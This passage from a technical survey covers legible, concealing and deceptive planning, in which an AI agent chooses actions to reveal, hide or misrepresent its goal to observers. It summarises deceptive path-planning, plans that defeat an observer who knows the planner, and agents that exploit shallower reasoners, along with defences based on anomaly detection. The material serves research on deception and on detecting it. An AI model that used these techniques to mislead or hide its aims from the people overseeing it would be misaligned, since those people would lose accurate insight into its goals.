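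In the 2019 experiments, the observer saw the name of each action, such as "load truck", but not the objects involved. Each of the three domains had 50 problems, with k = 3 and j = 2.

| Domain | Concealing: seconds | Concealing: actions | Legible: seconds | Legible: actions | Optimal: seconds | Optimal: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-world | 196.9 | 12.3 | 213.7 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
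| Logistics | 206.1 | 28.6 | 247.9 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 23.7 |
| Driverlog | 145.0 | 14.3 | 186.1 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 11.2 |

Both aims made plans 15 to 29 per cent longer than optimal, and these plans took far longer to compute. The averages leave out the 25 of 150 problems that reached the 20-minute limit. The test for legibility was also fairly lenient. Each problem had five candidate goals, but the planner considered only three and had to rule out only one.

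### Why legibility is the harder test

The paper proves that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is *EXPSPACE-complete*. This means that a computer can solve the problem with memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size, and that the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within that limit.

The first half of the proof shows that exponential memory is enough. With F yes-or-no facts there are 2^F states, and since a belief is a set of states, there are at most 2^(2^F) beliefs. The shortest plan never repeats a situation, which limits its length. A procedure that guesses one action at a time has to store only the current situation and a step counter, and both fit in exponential memory. By Savitch's theorem, a procedure that doesn't guess also needs only exponential memory.

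The second half starts from a known EXPSPACE-complete problem, in which an agent that does not know its initial state and gets no feedback needs one sequence of actions that achieves a goal φ from every state it might be in. The proof transfers this lack of information to the observer. The candidate goals are φ and "not φ", and the actor looks for a 1-legible plan for φ. After such a plan, φ is true in every state the observer considers possible, so the same actions would have worked from all the initial states. As printed, the proof gives the observer no observations, which would also hide the actions. The argument seems to need observations that reveal only the action.

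This half works for legibility but not for concealment, because every plan that reaches the true goal is 1-ambiguous. The definitions make concealment easier. To show that a plan is k-ambiguous, meaning that its observations fit at least k goals, it is enough to find k runs that produce the same observations and achieve k different goals between them. A search can build these runs side by side while storing only k states, so it needs at most polynomial memory, as in ordinary planning. To show that a plan is j-legible, meaning that its observations fit at most j goals, the planner must establish that no run with those observations achieves a forbidden goal, which depends on the whole belief. The two aims share their transitions, and the published algorithm stores the full belief for both, so it misses the memory saving available for concealment.

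### A friend and an enemy watching at once

With two observers, the planner searches over triples made up of a world state and each observer's belief. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, give an example with four packages, two at factory A and two at factory B. A truck must deliver a particular two of them, so there are six possible pairs. A friendly observer can see which factory each package comes from, while a hostile one cannot tell any of the packages apart. If the truck loads one package at each factory, the friendly observer can only narrow the six pairs to four. If it loads both packages at factory A, the friendly observer knows the pair, while the hostile one still cannot rule out any of the six.

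Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its *goal difference*, the number of goals the hostile observer still considers possible minus the number the friendly observer does, divided by n − 1. Loading both packages at A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, and taking one from each factory scores 0.4. The actor can favour one observer only because their observation functions differ. If both observers had the same sensors and started with the same belief, their beliefs would always match and every plan would score 0.

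The experiments compared an integer program, which finds the best plan of a given length, with a version of the earlier search, which accepts any plan that meets preset limits. The integer program scored higher on three small domains but could not run on the larger ones. The search's average scores on those were 0.26 in blocks-world, 0.24 in logistics and 0.36 in Driverlog. With five candidate goals, these scores mean that the hostile observer was left with only about one more possible goal than the friendly observer.

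*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to paths across a plane. Each observer sees only one region and has a motive M between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). Legibility is Dragan and colleagues' weighted average of the probability of the true goal, and illegibility is 1 minus legibility. The objective adds M × legibility for each friendly observer and |M| × illegibility for each hostile one. Apart from a constant, this is the sum of M × legibility over all observers, so friendly and hostile observers differ only in the sign of the weight on legibility.

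Their planner, DUBIOUS, does not optimise this sum directly. It has two strategies for hostile observers. The decoy strategy maximises the probability of a chosen false goal. The ambiguous strategy is meant to keep the goals equally probable, but DUBIOUS implements it by penalising time spent in the hostile observer's view. The table shows legibility for three arrangements of one friendly and one hostile observer.

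| Views and motives | Path | Legibility to friend | Legibility to enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping, +1 and −1 | straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | ambiguous | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friend's view inside enemy's, +1 and −0.25 | straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Enemy's view inside friend's, +0.25 and −1 | straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
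| | decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the two observers' views only partly overlap, the robot can reveal its goal to the friend before entering the enemy's view, but if one view lies inside the other, legibility falls for both observers. In that case the planner's path scores worse than a straight line on the paper's own objective (0.54 against 0.57), probably because DUBIOUS rewards belief in the decoy instead of disbelief in the true goal.

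The 0 in the table appears because Yammanuru and colleagues, by convention, set the probability of every goal to 0 if the observer never sees the robot. An observer who applied Bayes' rule would keep the prior probabilities or update them based on the robot's absence, as in Lepers and colleagues' model.

### Hiding the real goal and showing a false one

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina use the same definition of success for concealing and misleading. They call a step truthful if the real goal is more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. *Dissimulation*, or hiding the real, covers every deceptive step. *Simulation*, or showing the false, covers those where some false goal is strictly more probable than the real one. The robot therefore only dissimulates in the centre aisle, but does both in the right aisle.

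Their observer ranks goals by how much closer the actor has come to each. At location n, this is the optimal cost from n to the goal minus the optimal cost from the start to the goal, and the lowest value marks the most probable goal. The route taken so far makes no difference. Let a be the optimal cost from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to a false goal and c the cost between the two goals. On the way from one goal to the other, suppose the two become equally probable at cost β from the real one. Then

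β − a = (c − β) − b, so β = (c + a − b)/2.

For example, if both goals are 10 units from the start and 8 units apart, β is 4. If there are no other candidate goals, the actor can stay deceptive until it is 4 units from its destination, and every step after that is truthful. With several false goals, the smallest β sets the limit.

Masters and Sardina compared an ordinary optimal path with four ways of reaching this last deceptive point, using 50 problems from game maps. The percentages are the share of paths that were deceptive halfway to that point and just before it.

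| Path | Average cost | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To the false goal first, then the real one | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the last deceptive point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, preferring the false goal's side | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding every truthful step | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Visiting the false goal made the route 74 per cent longer, while avoiding truthful steps was equally deceptive and made it 15 per cent longer. The shorter route took about a thousand times as long to compute, although preparing a map of the probabilities in advance would remove most of that work. Masters and Sardina also expect a person to notice when the actor reaches the false goal and doesn't stop. Their simulated observer can't detect this because it uses only the current location.

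### Beliefs that cannot be false and journeys that end

The three aims are interchangeable only if each test has a reachable pair that passes it. In the set-based framework, the observer's first belief includes the actual state, and every update keeps it because the action that occurred always fits the observation. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that if only one goal remains possible, it is the true one. So no choice of k or j can mislead the observer. The operator K has the same limit. A framework can represent a misled observer only if its updates can exclude the actual world, as they do in the two-event models, or make the true goal improbable.

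Once the observer sees the robot stop in room A, no plan passes the tests for concealment or misleading. Masters and Sardina make the same point about any fully visible path. A planner can still conceal its goal or mislead the observer along the way, but this requires a score for the observer's intermediate beliefs. If the observer's sensors cannot identify the final state, the planner can conceal or mislead to the end.

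### An observer who knows the aim

So far, U has described an observer who expects the robot to act efficiently, whether or not it wants to mislead. Suppose instead that the observer knows the robot wants to mislead, and expects it to enter the right aisle if it wants A and the left if it wants B. Entering the right aisle now reveals that the robot wants A. The same move from the same starting pair leads to a different belief, so the transitions depend on whether the robot wants to mislead.

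Misleading the observer is the only aim that fails when the observer knows about it. If the observer knows that the robot wants to be legible, the left aisle proves that the goal is A, where before it only made A probable. If the observer knows that the robot wants to conceal its goal, the centre aisle still reveals nothing about the goal, because the robot would take it for either room. A robot known to be misleading could respond by going left, but the observer might expect that too, which leads to more deeply nested beliefs.

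Concealment survives only if the observations would have been the same for another goal, and a k-ambiguous plan doesn't guarantee this. An observer with a copy of a deterministic planner can run it for each candidate goal and see which run produces the observations. The 2018 version of the framework assumes that the observer has no access to the computation, and suggests adding random noise to the heuristic otherwise. The 2019 version adds a procedure for this case:

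1. Choose k candidate goals at random, including the true one.
2. Pick one of the k at random and plan as if it were the true goal.
3. Keep the observations from that plan and discard the plan itself.
4. Find a plan that produces the same observations but reaches the real goal.

The paper claims that even an observer with unlimited computing power can then identify the true goal with probability at most 1/k. This limit requires the goals to have equal prior probabilities, a condition that Kulkarni and colleagues state in their paper on two observers. Even then, the limit can fail when some sets of goals have no solution, because the planner then tries another set. Suppose k is 2 and the planner can find plans for {A, B} and {B, C} but not for {A, C}. An actor that wants A always gets {A, B}, while one that wants B gets it half the time. An observer who works out that the set is {A, B} should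 therefore give A a probability of two thirds, which is above the claimed limit of one half.

The protected version took 28 to 60 per cent longer than generating the ambiguous observations alone. The legible planner has no such procedure and plans for the true goal. Concealment therefore requires more than a different goal test when the observer may know how the planner works.

Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer who does not expect deception, and consider this reasonable for a first or only encounter. Yammanuru and colleagues add that an observer may learn to recognise a deceptive path that the robot uses repeatedly. So U can change from one journey to the next even if nobody tells the observer what the robot wants.

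### The truth of the belief and the intention behind it

Openness and deception can use the same operators and still differ in whether the belief the actor wants to produce is true. A planner can check this within a pair by comparing the observer's belief with the actor's real goal. An actor that is being legible aims to produce a true belief, while one that is misleading the observer aims to produce a false one. An actor that conceals its goal aims for neither, because an observer who gives each room a probability of one half is uninformed but not mistaken. Masters and Sardina still classify concealment as deception, following a general theory of deception in which hiding the truth is enough.

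They can also differ in what the actor intends, which the pair does not record. A robot that ignores the observer has no reason to prefer the left aisle to the centre, since both have a cost of 6. If it chooses at random, it reveals its goal on some journeys and conceals it on others, without intending either. A robot whose score includes a gain of w · P(B) from the observer's belief intends to mislead, but its route does not show this when w is so low that it takes the centre aisle and leaves the observer in doubt.

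The preface to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that the techniques that let a system explain itself to people can also help it lie to them. It therefore argues that systems should understand people's mental models without exploiting those models to cause harm. It leaves open whether systems should tell white lies, which are kindly meant but aim to create a false belief.

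## How deeply beliefs are nested, and what depth costs

An observer who knows that some robots mislead has to consider what a robot wants the observer to believe. That adds a level to the observer's reasoning, and the robot can respond by adding another. People often call such reasoning *second-order*, but the number of levels depends on what one counts as a level.

| Condition | Formula | Belief operators | Attitudes, if the task goal counts as one |
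|---|---|---|---|
| The observer believes the goal is A | Bₒ gA | 1 | 2 |
| The robot believes that the observer believes it | Bₐ Bₒ gA | 2 | 3 |
| The observer believes that the robot believes this | Bₒ Bₐ Bₒ gA | 3 | 4 |

The logic treats gA as a plain fact, so Bₒ gA has nesting depth one. But gA describes what the robot wants. If wanting is a mental attitude, the observer's belief is an attitude about an attitude, and so second-order. In Persiani and Hellström's formulation, the robot's goal is that the observer thinks the robot's goal is G, which can be written as the belief goal Bₒ gA. This formulation contains three attitudes (the robot's aim, the observer's thought and the task goal), only one of which is a belief. The label "second-order" fits if one counts only the attitudes the robot has to represent and leaves out its own aim.

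The formula Bₐ Bₒ gA is the robot's test of success. It has the same truth value as Bₒ gA as long as the robot knows exactly what the observer has seen. Suppose the robot takes the left aisle but cannot tell whether the observer's camera is on. If the camera is on, the observer believes gA, but the robot doesn't believe that the observer does. A robot that needs to be sure of its success must plan for the deeper formula, and may need a reply from the observer.

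### An observer who expects deception

Suppose the observer thinks that a share q of robots mislead, by taking the right aisle when they want A and the left aisle when they want B. The rest follow the exponential rule with β = 1. Then

P(right | A) = q + (1 − q) · 0.063
P(right | B) = (1 − q) · 0.468

and Bayes' rule gives the posterior. The last column of the table shows how much the robot must value the observer's certainty of B, in units of cost, before the right aisle is better than the centre.

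| q | P(A) after right | P(A) after left | w needed to prefer right to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 8.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 20.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | never |

The right aisle stops misleading the observer when q reaches about 0.29. The observer's suspicion also makes it misread honest robots. At q = 0.5, when a robot goes left to be legible, the observer thinks B is more than twice as probable as A.

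A robot that knows about this suspicion can exploit it. At q = 0.5, taking the left aisle raises P(B) to 0.69, and misleading the observer no longer requires more effort than taking the centre. An observer who expected this would again take the left aisle as a sign of A. The best aisle for misleading therefore changes sides as the reasoning gets deeper, and a robot that stops reasoning one level too early or too late helps the observer.

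*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of depth as a separate step before any inference about beliefs. An agent that reasons too shallowly can miss hostile intent. One that reasons too deeply in a cooperative task can see harm where there is none, as the suspicious observer does when an honest robot goes left.

The regress can also end in an equilibrium, in which neither side reasons more deeply than the other. Suppose half of all robots want to mislead, each with w = 10. The misleading robots bound for A take the right aisle 14 per cent of the time and the centre otherwise, those bound for B do the same with the left aisle, and the observer knows these rates. P(B) after the right aisle is then 0.70. For a misleading robot bound for A, the right aisle is worth 10 × 0.70 − 8 = −1, the centre 10 × 0.50 − 6 = −1 and the left −3, so it gains nothing by changing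 its habits. But this equilibrium depends on a strong assumption. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* that the standard equilibrium concept requires everyone to have full knowledge of the world and of everyone else's behaviour.

### A formula for suspicion

A misleading robot may want the observer not to suspect anything. One way to write this starts with a formula H, meaning that the robot knows something about its goal that it believes the observer doesn't know:

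H = (Bₐ gA ∧ Bₐ ¬Bₒ gA) ∨ (Bₐ gB ∧ Bₐ ¬Bₒ gB)

"The observer does not believe that the robot is hiding something" is then ¬Bₒ H, which has nesting depth three.

In the two-event model, this formula is true after the right aisle, because the misled observer thinks that both agents know the goal to be B. It is false after the centre aisle, because the observer considers two worlds possible, and in both the robot knows its goal and believes that the observer does not. An observer kept in doubt can therefore tell that it lacks some information, but a misled observer cannot.

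H is still a poor definition of hiding, because it is also true of a robot that took the centre aisle without considering the observer.

### All depths at once, or a tower of levels

A model made of worlds and arrows specifies beliefs at every depth, because checking a more deeply nested belief only takes more steps along the same arrows. The model also determines *common belief*, which is to belief what common knowledge is to knowledge. A statement is common belief if it is true in every world you can reach from the current one by following one or more arrows, whoever the arrows belong to.

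After the robot takes the left aisle, gA is common belief. After it takes the right aisle, only the observer believes that gB is common belief, because the robot's arrow leads to a world where the goal is A.

The robot achieves common belief in one move because both agents take the observer to have seen it. Messages that might get lost can't achieve this. Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, use the puzzle of two generals who must attack together and whose messenger may be captured on each trip. Suppose general *a*'s message that the attack is at dawn arrives. General *b* now knows the plan, but *a* doesn't know that *b* knows. If *b* sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, *a* knows that *b* knows, but *b* doesn't know that *a* knows this. Each delivery adds one level, and no finite number of deliveries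 produces common knowledge. A planner trying to reach common knowledge this way would search forever, because every delivery leads to a new state.

Probabilistic models usually build the levels one at a time. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state directly and keeps a probability for each state it might be in. The *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, adds the other agent's *type* to the state. A type consists of that agent's preferences, abilities and beliefs, and those beliefs may be about the first agent. The number of times this nesting repeats is the agent's *depth of mentalising*.

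| Depth of mentalising | In the robot example |
|---|---|
| −1 | a robot that travels efficiently and ignores the observer |
| 0 | an observer who infers the goal by expecting efficiency |
| 1 | a robot that chooses an aisle for its effect on that observer |
| 2 | an observer who allows for such a robot |

An agent at level k in Alon and colleagues' model expects every other agent to be at level k − 1. The suspicious observer above is more flexible because it allows for robots of both level −1 and level 1. Alon and colleagues suggest such a mixture as future work. With or without the mixture, the hierarchy has a bottom level where an agent doesn't think about anyone else, so it contains no common belief.

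### Deceiving from one level up

Alon and colleagues argue that an agent can't correctly interpret another with a greater depth of mentalising, since it would have to model an agent that is modelling it. This gives the deeper agent an advantage. In earlier work on buyers and sellers (2023), they found that buyers with more depth feigned interest in an item they did not want. The seller formed a false belief about the buyer's preferences and offered the item the buyer really wanted at a lower price. A seller with enough depth to model such a buyer could give the feigned interest less weight.

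Their 2024 simulations use a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The level-0 receiver considers three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two try to keep as much as they can. Their thresholds, the shares they must keep before a deal is worth anything to them, are 0.1 and 0.5.

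The receiver does well against threshold senders by refusing low offers until the sender raises them. Refusing a random sender is pointless, because its next offer doesn't depend on the response. A level-1 sender exploits this by opening with a fairly generous offer, which a threshold sender would be unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that it is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low offers don't change the receiver's mind, and it accepts them. On average, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40 per cent more than the receiver expected, and a sender with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70 per cent more.

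The disguise works only because the receiver's list includes a type that fits any behaviour. The robot's observer could be fooled in the same way if it thought β might be 0, because it could then explain any strange route as aimless wandering.

Alon and colleagues' defence lets the receiver notice that something is wrong without understanding what. After each round, the receiver simulates the offers each type of sender would have made and applies two checks. The first tests whether the real offers look typical for that type. For some types, this check uses the compression program gzip, because overly repetitive sequences compress too well. The second tests whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the expected range. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver refuses every further offer, which costs both players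 money.

The level-1 sender knows about the defence, so while it still poses as random, it varies its offers and makes enough good ones to keep the receiver's earnings within range. With one pair of settings for the two checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

That ratio overstates the defence's benefit to the receiver, because it can fall while both players earn less. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with the undefended game. Strict settings also made the receiver break off games with senders that really were random. None of the 25 settings tested was best against every sender. Alon and colleagues describe the outcome as fairer but potentially less profitable. The main benefit may be deterrence, because the sender with the 0.5 threshold took part only when the checks were loose.

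The robot's observer could use a similar check over several journeys. Suppose it watches three trips that begin in the right aisle and end in room A. If robots bound for A are only occasionally inefficient, each trip has a 6 per cent chance of starting this way, and the chance of three in a row is about one in 4,000. An observer that can't represent a deceptive robot could still conclude that its model of robots is wrong, but it would not know whether the cause was deception, a blocked aisle or a fault.

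Each added level of recursion requires more computation. To predict an agent at level k − 1, an agent at level k must work out what each possible type would do, which depends on that type's model of level k − 2, and so on. With three types at every level and no reuse of results, going down three levels means solving 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 simpler planning problems. Each problem can be large. One round of the ultimatum game has 22 possible outcomes, so twelve rounds have about 13 quadrillion possible histories, and Alon and colleagues use a sampling method for the level-1 sender instead of examining them all. With a fixed number of levels, types and rounds, an exact calculation would still eventually end, which is not guaranteed in epistemic planning.

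### When no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists

The *plan existence problem* is to decide whether some sequence of the available actions makes the goal formula true. It is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A planner can try all sequences of one action, then two, then three, and will eventually find a plan if there is one, but the search may never end if there is none.

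The goal formula and the preconditions of events each have a nesting depth. The goal "the observer believes gB" has depth one. If the robot can perform an action only when the observer does not yet believe gB, that precondition also has depth one. The depth of the preconditions determines whether the problem is decidable.

| Preconditions | Postconditions | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| facts only | none | decidable (PSPACE-complete) |
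| facts only | facts only | decidable |
| depth 1 | none | undecidable |
| depth 1 | facts only | undecidable |
| depth 2 | none | undecidable |

Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that the unrestricted problem is undecidable. They encoded a Turing machine as a planning problem that has a solution only if the machine halts. Aucher and Bolander did the same in 2013 with a simpler, two-counter machine. Both proofs use the worlds as memory. An update can add worlds, so the memory has no fixed limit, and preconditions about belief let an event in one world depend on what is true in neighbouring worlds. If preconditions mention only facts, whether an event applies in a world depends only on the facts in that world, and the resulting models are regular enough for a finite automaton to describe.

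The case of depth-1 preconditions without postconditions remained open until Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, settled it. (A table in Burigana and colleagues' paper lists depth-1 preconditions with factual postconditions as decidable, but their own text and the other papers have the opposite, so the entry is probably a slip.)

Achilleos starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about tiles that each have one string of digits on the top and another on the bottom. The player may use each tile any number of times and has to line up tiles so that the top and bottom rows match. For example, take three tiles with 1 over 101, 10 over 00, and 011 over 11. Playing the first, third, second and third tiles gives 101110011 in both rows. The problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine for every set of tiles whether a solution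 exists.

Achilleos constructs a planning problem with two stages. In the first, each action adds a tile by extending two chains of worlds, one for the top row and one for the bottom. An irreversible action then begins the second stage, in which each action removes a digit from the end of both chains. If the two digits differ, a marker disappears and the plan has failed. The goal is to remove both chains completely, which is possible only if the rows match. Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because they only have to describe worlds one arrow away, for instance to test whether a world is at the end of a chain.

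The undecidability proof covers two or more agents whatever the logic of their beliefs, including S5 and KD45. With a single agent, the problem is decidable if the agent knows what it doesn't know, as in both of those logics. The difficulty therefore comes from beliefs about other agents, and one robot with one observer is enough to produce it.

The depth of the goal instead raises the upper bound on planning time. In *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2019) study a harder problem in which an environment also makes moves. Ordinary planning is the special case where the environment stays idle. If preconditions and postconditions contain only facts and the goal has depth at most k, they can solve the problem in (k + 1)-fold exponential time. The bound is doubly exponential for Bₒ gA, triply exponential for Bₐ Bₒ gA, and fourfold exponential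 for ¬Bₒ H. Such bounds grow quickly. For example, 2^(2^3) is 256, and 2^256 has 78 digits. These are upper limits, and Maubert and colleagues do not claim that each extra level adds an exponential to the time actually needed.

Depth also matters less than one might expect for an observer who only tracks beliefs. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) examines the problem of deciding whether a formula is true after a given sequence of actions is applied to an initial model. This problem is PSPACE-complete and already NP-hard for formulas of depth one, so keeping the formula shallow does not make it easy. It becomes manageable if both the number of actions and the number of events in each action are small. The robot's actions have two events each, so ten moves turn the two initial worlds into at most 2,048, and checking a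 formula in a model of that size is quick at any depth.

### Intention as an extra fact

An observer who interprets moves as attempts to influence its beliefs might seem to need preconditions about belief, which would put the robot in the undecidable class. In simple cases, one additional fact is enough. Let m mean that the robot is the misleading sort. There are now four initial worlds, since the goal can be A or B and the robot can be honest or misleading. The interpreted events have these preconditions:

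| First move | Precondition of the interpreted event |
|---|---|
| Left aisle | (¬m ∧ gA) ∨ (m ∧ gB) |
| Centre aisle | ¬m |
| Right aisle | (¬m ∧ gB) ∨ (m ∧ gA) |

None of them mentions belief, so planning with them is decidable. After the robot takes the right aisle, the observer considers two worlds possible, one with an honest robot bound for B and one with a misleading robot bound for A. The observer is therefore unsure of the goal, in agreement with the posterior of about 0.29 at q. If the robot then turns towards A, only the misleading robot fits, and the observer correctly believes both gA and m. The trusting observer in the original model lost all its accessible worlds at this point. The suspicious observer's beliefs stay consistent, without any ranking of worlds, because it had already considered that the robot might be misleading.

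The new observer can also be fooled. It expects misleading robots never to use the centre aisle, so if one does, the observer concludes that it is honest.

The extra fact works because it stands for a fixed habit. A cleverer robot would take the right aisle only while the observer does not yet believe gB, a condition that contains a belief operator. A modeller could replace that condition with another fact, such as "the observer has settled on B", and have the postconditions of each move update it. The model would stay in the decidable class, but the modeller would have to maintain by hand a copy of a belief the model already contains. The copy is reliable only if the facts it tracks and the latest move determine what the observer believes next. They do in the robot example, because it has few moves and few possible beliefs. Preconditions about belief become hard to avoid when the relevant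 beliefs depend on a history of unlimited length, as when the generals exchange messages.

Undecidability is also a property of the whole class of problems, so a particular problem whose preconditions include beliefs may still be easy. For example, in a building where the robot can make only a few moves, a planner could try them all.

### Limiting the depth or the models

A planner can guarantee an answer by fixing a maximum depth in advance. RP-MEP, the planner by Muise and colleagues that Shvo and colleagues used for goal recognition, does this by turning each nested belief up to the limit into a separate yes-or-no fact. The result is an ordinary planning problem with a finite number of states, but the translation grows quickly. With n agents, there are n + n² + … + n^d chains of the form "agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes that…" up to depth d. For five agents, that is 5 chains at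 depth 1 and 155 at depth 3, and each chain needs its own fact for everything the agents might have beliefs about.

This fits the running times that Shvo and colleagues reported, in which RP-MEP slowed sharply as depth rose from 1 to 3 while Efp did not. Efp searches over models made of worlds and arrows, and these models already include the deeper beliefs.

A fixed limit also rules out common belief, which no finite set of chains can express. A planner that stops at depth 1 can check Bₒ gB but not ¬Bₒ H, so it can't search for a plan that misleads the observer without arousing suspicion.

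Burigana and colleagues leave the formulas alone and restrict the models instead. They add an axiom called *commutativity* to the logic of knowledge:

Kᵢ Kⱼ φ → Kⱼ Kᵢ φ

Under the axiom, if one agent knows that a second knows φ, the second must also know that the first knows φ. For two agents, knowing that the other knows φ then amounts to common knowledge of φ. For any group, a single chain of "knows that" that includes each member once is enough for common knowledge. Models that satisfy the axiom can have only a limited number of different worlds, so a planner can search them all. In the generals puzzle, the planner rejects the state immediately after the first message arrives, because *b* knows that *a* knows the plan but *a* does not know that *b* knows it, which violates the axiom. The planner then stops and reports that there is no solution.

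The robot with the uncertain camera violates the axiom in the same way. If the observer has seen the left aisle and worked out the goal, it knows that the robot knows the goal is A, but the robot doesn't know that the observer knows. Under commutativity, the observer can learn the goal only if the robot is aware that it has. Burigana and colleagues recommend the axiom for teams that act in full view of one another, and show that it covers a planning system by Kominis and Geffner and part of another, mA*.

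They also study a weaker axiom, under which the order of the agents is irrelevant only in chains that repeat the pair of agents b times. For any b above 1, planning is decidable with two agents, such as a robot and one observer, but undecidable with three or more, such as a robot watched by a friend and an enemy.

None of this helps a robot designed to mislead, because misleading requires a logic of belief. Burigana and colleagues say their results do not carry over easily to KD45, a standard logic of belief.

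Better heuristics, including those a neural network learns from solved problems, can shorten the search when a plan exists, but they can't make an undecidable problem decidable. A planner that uses them still needs a separate rule for when to stop if it hasn't found a plan.

### When the observer can act

A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which is enough if the observer only watches. If someone can close a door in response to the robot's first move, the robot needs a *strategy*, which gives an action for every possible course of events. Maubert and colleagues extend dynamic epistemic logic to two kinds of such games. In the first, a controller and an environment take turns choosing actions, both see everything, and the agents whose beliefs matter remain passive. In the second, the agents are the players, and each can base its choices only on what it knows.

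| What the planner looks for | Public announcements | Public actions | Conditions about facts only | No restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| A strategy for the controller | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Strategies for a team of agents | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable in general | undecidable |

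A public action is recognised by every agent when it occurs, and a public announcement is a public action that changes no facts. With either kind, having an opponent increases the computation needed but leaves the problem decidable. These actions are of little use for misleading an observer, however, because the observer must mistake one event for another. The two-event encoding therefore belongs in the column for conditions about facts only.

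In that column, finding strategies for a team is undecidable even with two players, because partners can each know something the other doesn't. Maubert and colleagues show that the problem is decidable if the team members can be ordered so that each knows at least as much as the next. A robot working alone against its observer has no partner, so it seems to meet this condition automatically.

For games between agents, however, Maubert and colleagues assume that all the arrows form equivalence relations, as in the logic of knowledge. Such a game can include an observer who closes the wrong door because it is unsure of the robot's goal, but not one who does so because it firmly but wrongly believes the robot is heading for room B.

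## Experiments with simulated and human observers

Most of the planners described so far were tested on a simulated observer built on the same assumptions that the planner used to choose its actions. Such a test can show that the search finds good plans for that observer, and how long the search takes. It can't show whether the plans would work on a different program or on a person, because it assumes that the observer model is correct.

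### One planner, three observers

*Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment that tested one legible planner with three kinds of observer, including one that reasons quite differently from the observer the planner expects. The model combines the state of the world with a variable that has one value for each candidate goal G. This value, written K_G, is read as "the observer knows that the goal is G". Its probability is the observer's posterior for G, so the model contains no arrows or nested beliefs, and K_G is not the knowledge operator of epistemic logic despite the notation.

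The planner tries to reach a posterior that satisfies

P(G*) ≥ 1/n + the highest probability of any other goal,

where G* is the true goal and n is the number of candidate goals. With two rooms, P(A) must be at least 0.75, which the robot achieves by taking the left aisle. With five candidate goals, 0.36 is enough if the other four are equally probable. The observer then "knows" the goal while thinking that the goal is more likely to be something else.

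Each plan's score is the negative of the average distance between the posterior and certainty about G*, much like the reward Lepers and colleagues later used. The actor doesn't also have to make progress towards G*. In one example, a robot wants to stack blocks to spell BASH, but the observer thinks it may be spelling HABS. The best plans for both words start by putting H on the table, so the robot picks up S first and builds ASH on top of B. This convinces the observer, but the word is unfinished, and the only move left is to take A off again. If the observer still had doubts, the robot could put A back and repeat the gesture. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an experiment by Warneken and others in which an adult repeatedly knocked into a closed cupboard to show a toddler that he wanted to put something inside.

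The three simulated observers infer goals in different ways:

- The *cost-difference observer* uses Ramírez and Geffner's formula from 2010.
- The *strict observer* uses their earlier method and rules out any goal for which the actions waste effort.
- The *landmark observer* looks for landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. A goal becomes more probable as the observer sees more of its landmarks, and less so if many other goals share them.

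The legible planner always models the observer as the cost-difference observer, and approximates that observer's calculations to save time. MacNally and colleagues compared the planner with LAMA, an ordinary planner that ignores observers, on nine domains. The table gives the number of actions the legible planner took to satisfy the condition on the posterior, divided by the number LAMA took. Values below 1 mean that the legible planner took fewer actions.

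| Domain | Cost-difference observer | Strict observer | Landmark observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Grid navigation | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Blocks Words | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Ticket to Ride | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Grid with obstacles | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Rover | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.78 |
| Intrusion detection | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.92 |
| Kitchen | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
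| Campus | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.34 |

Against the cost-difference observer, the legible planner was faster in all 20 Logistics problems and in 22 of 23 Blocks Words problems. In Campus it was faster in only 4 of 16 problems and tied in the rest. It was also practical, averaging 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to choose an action.

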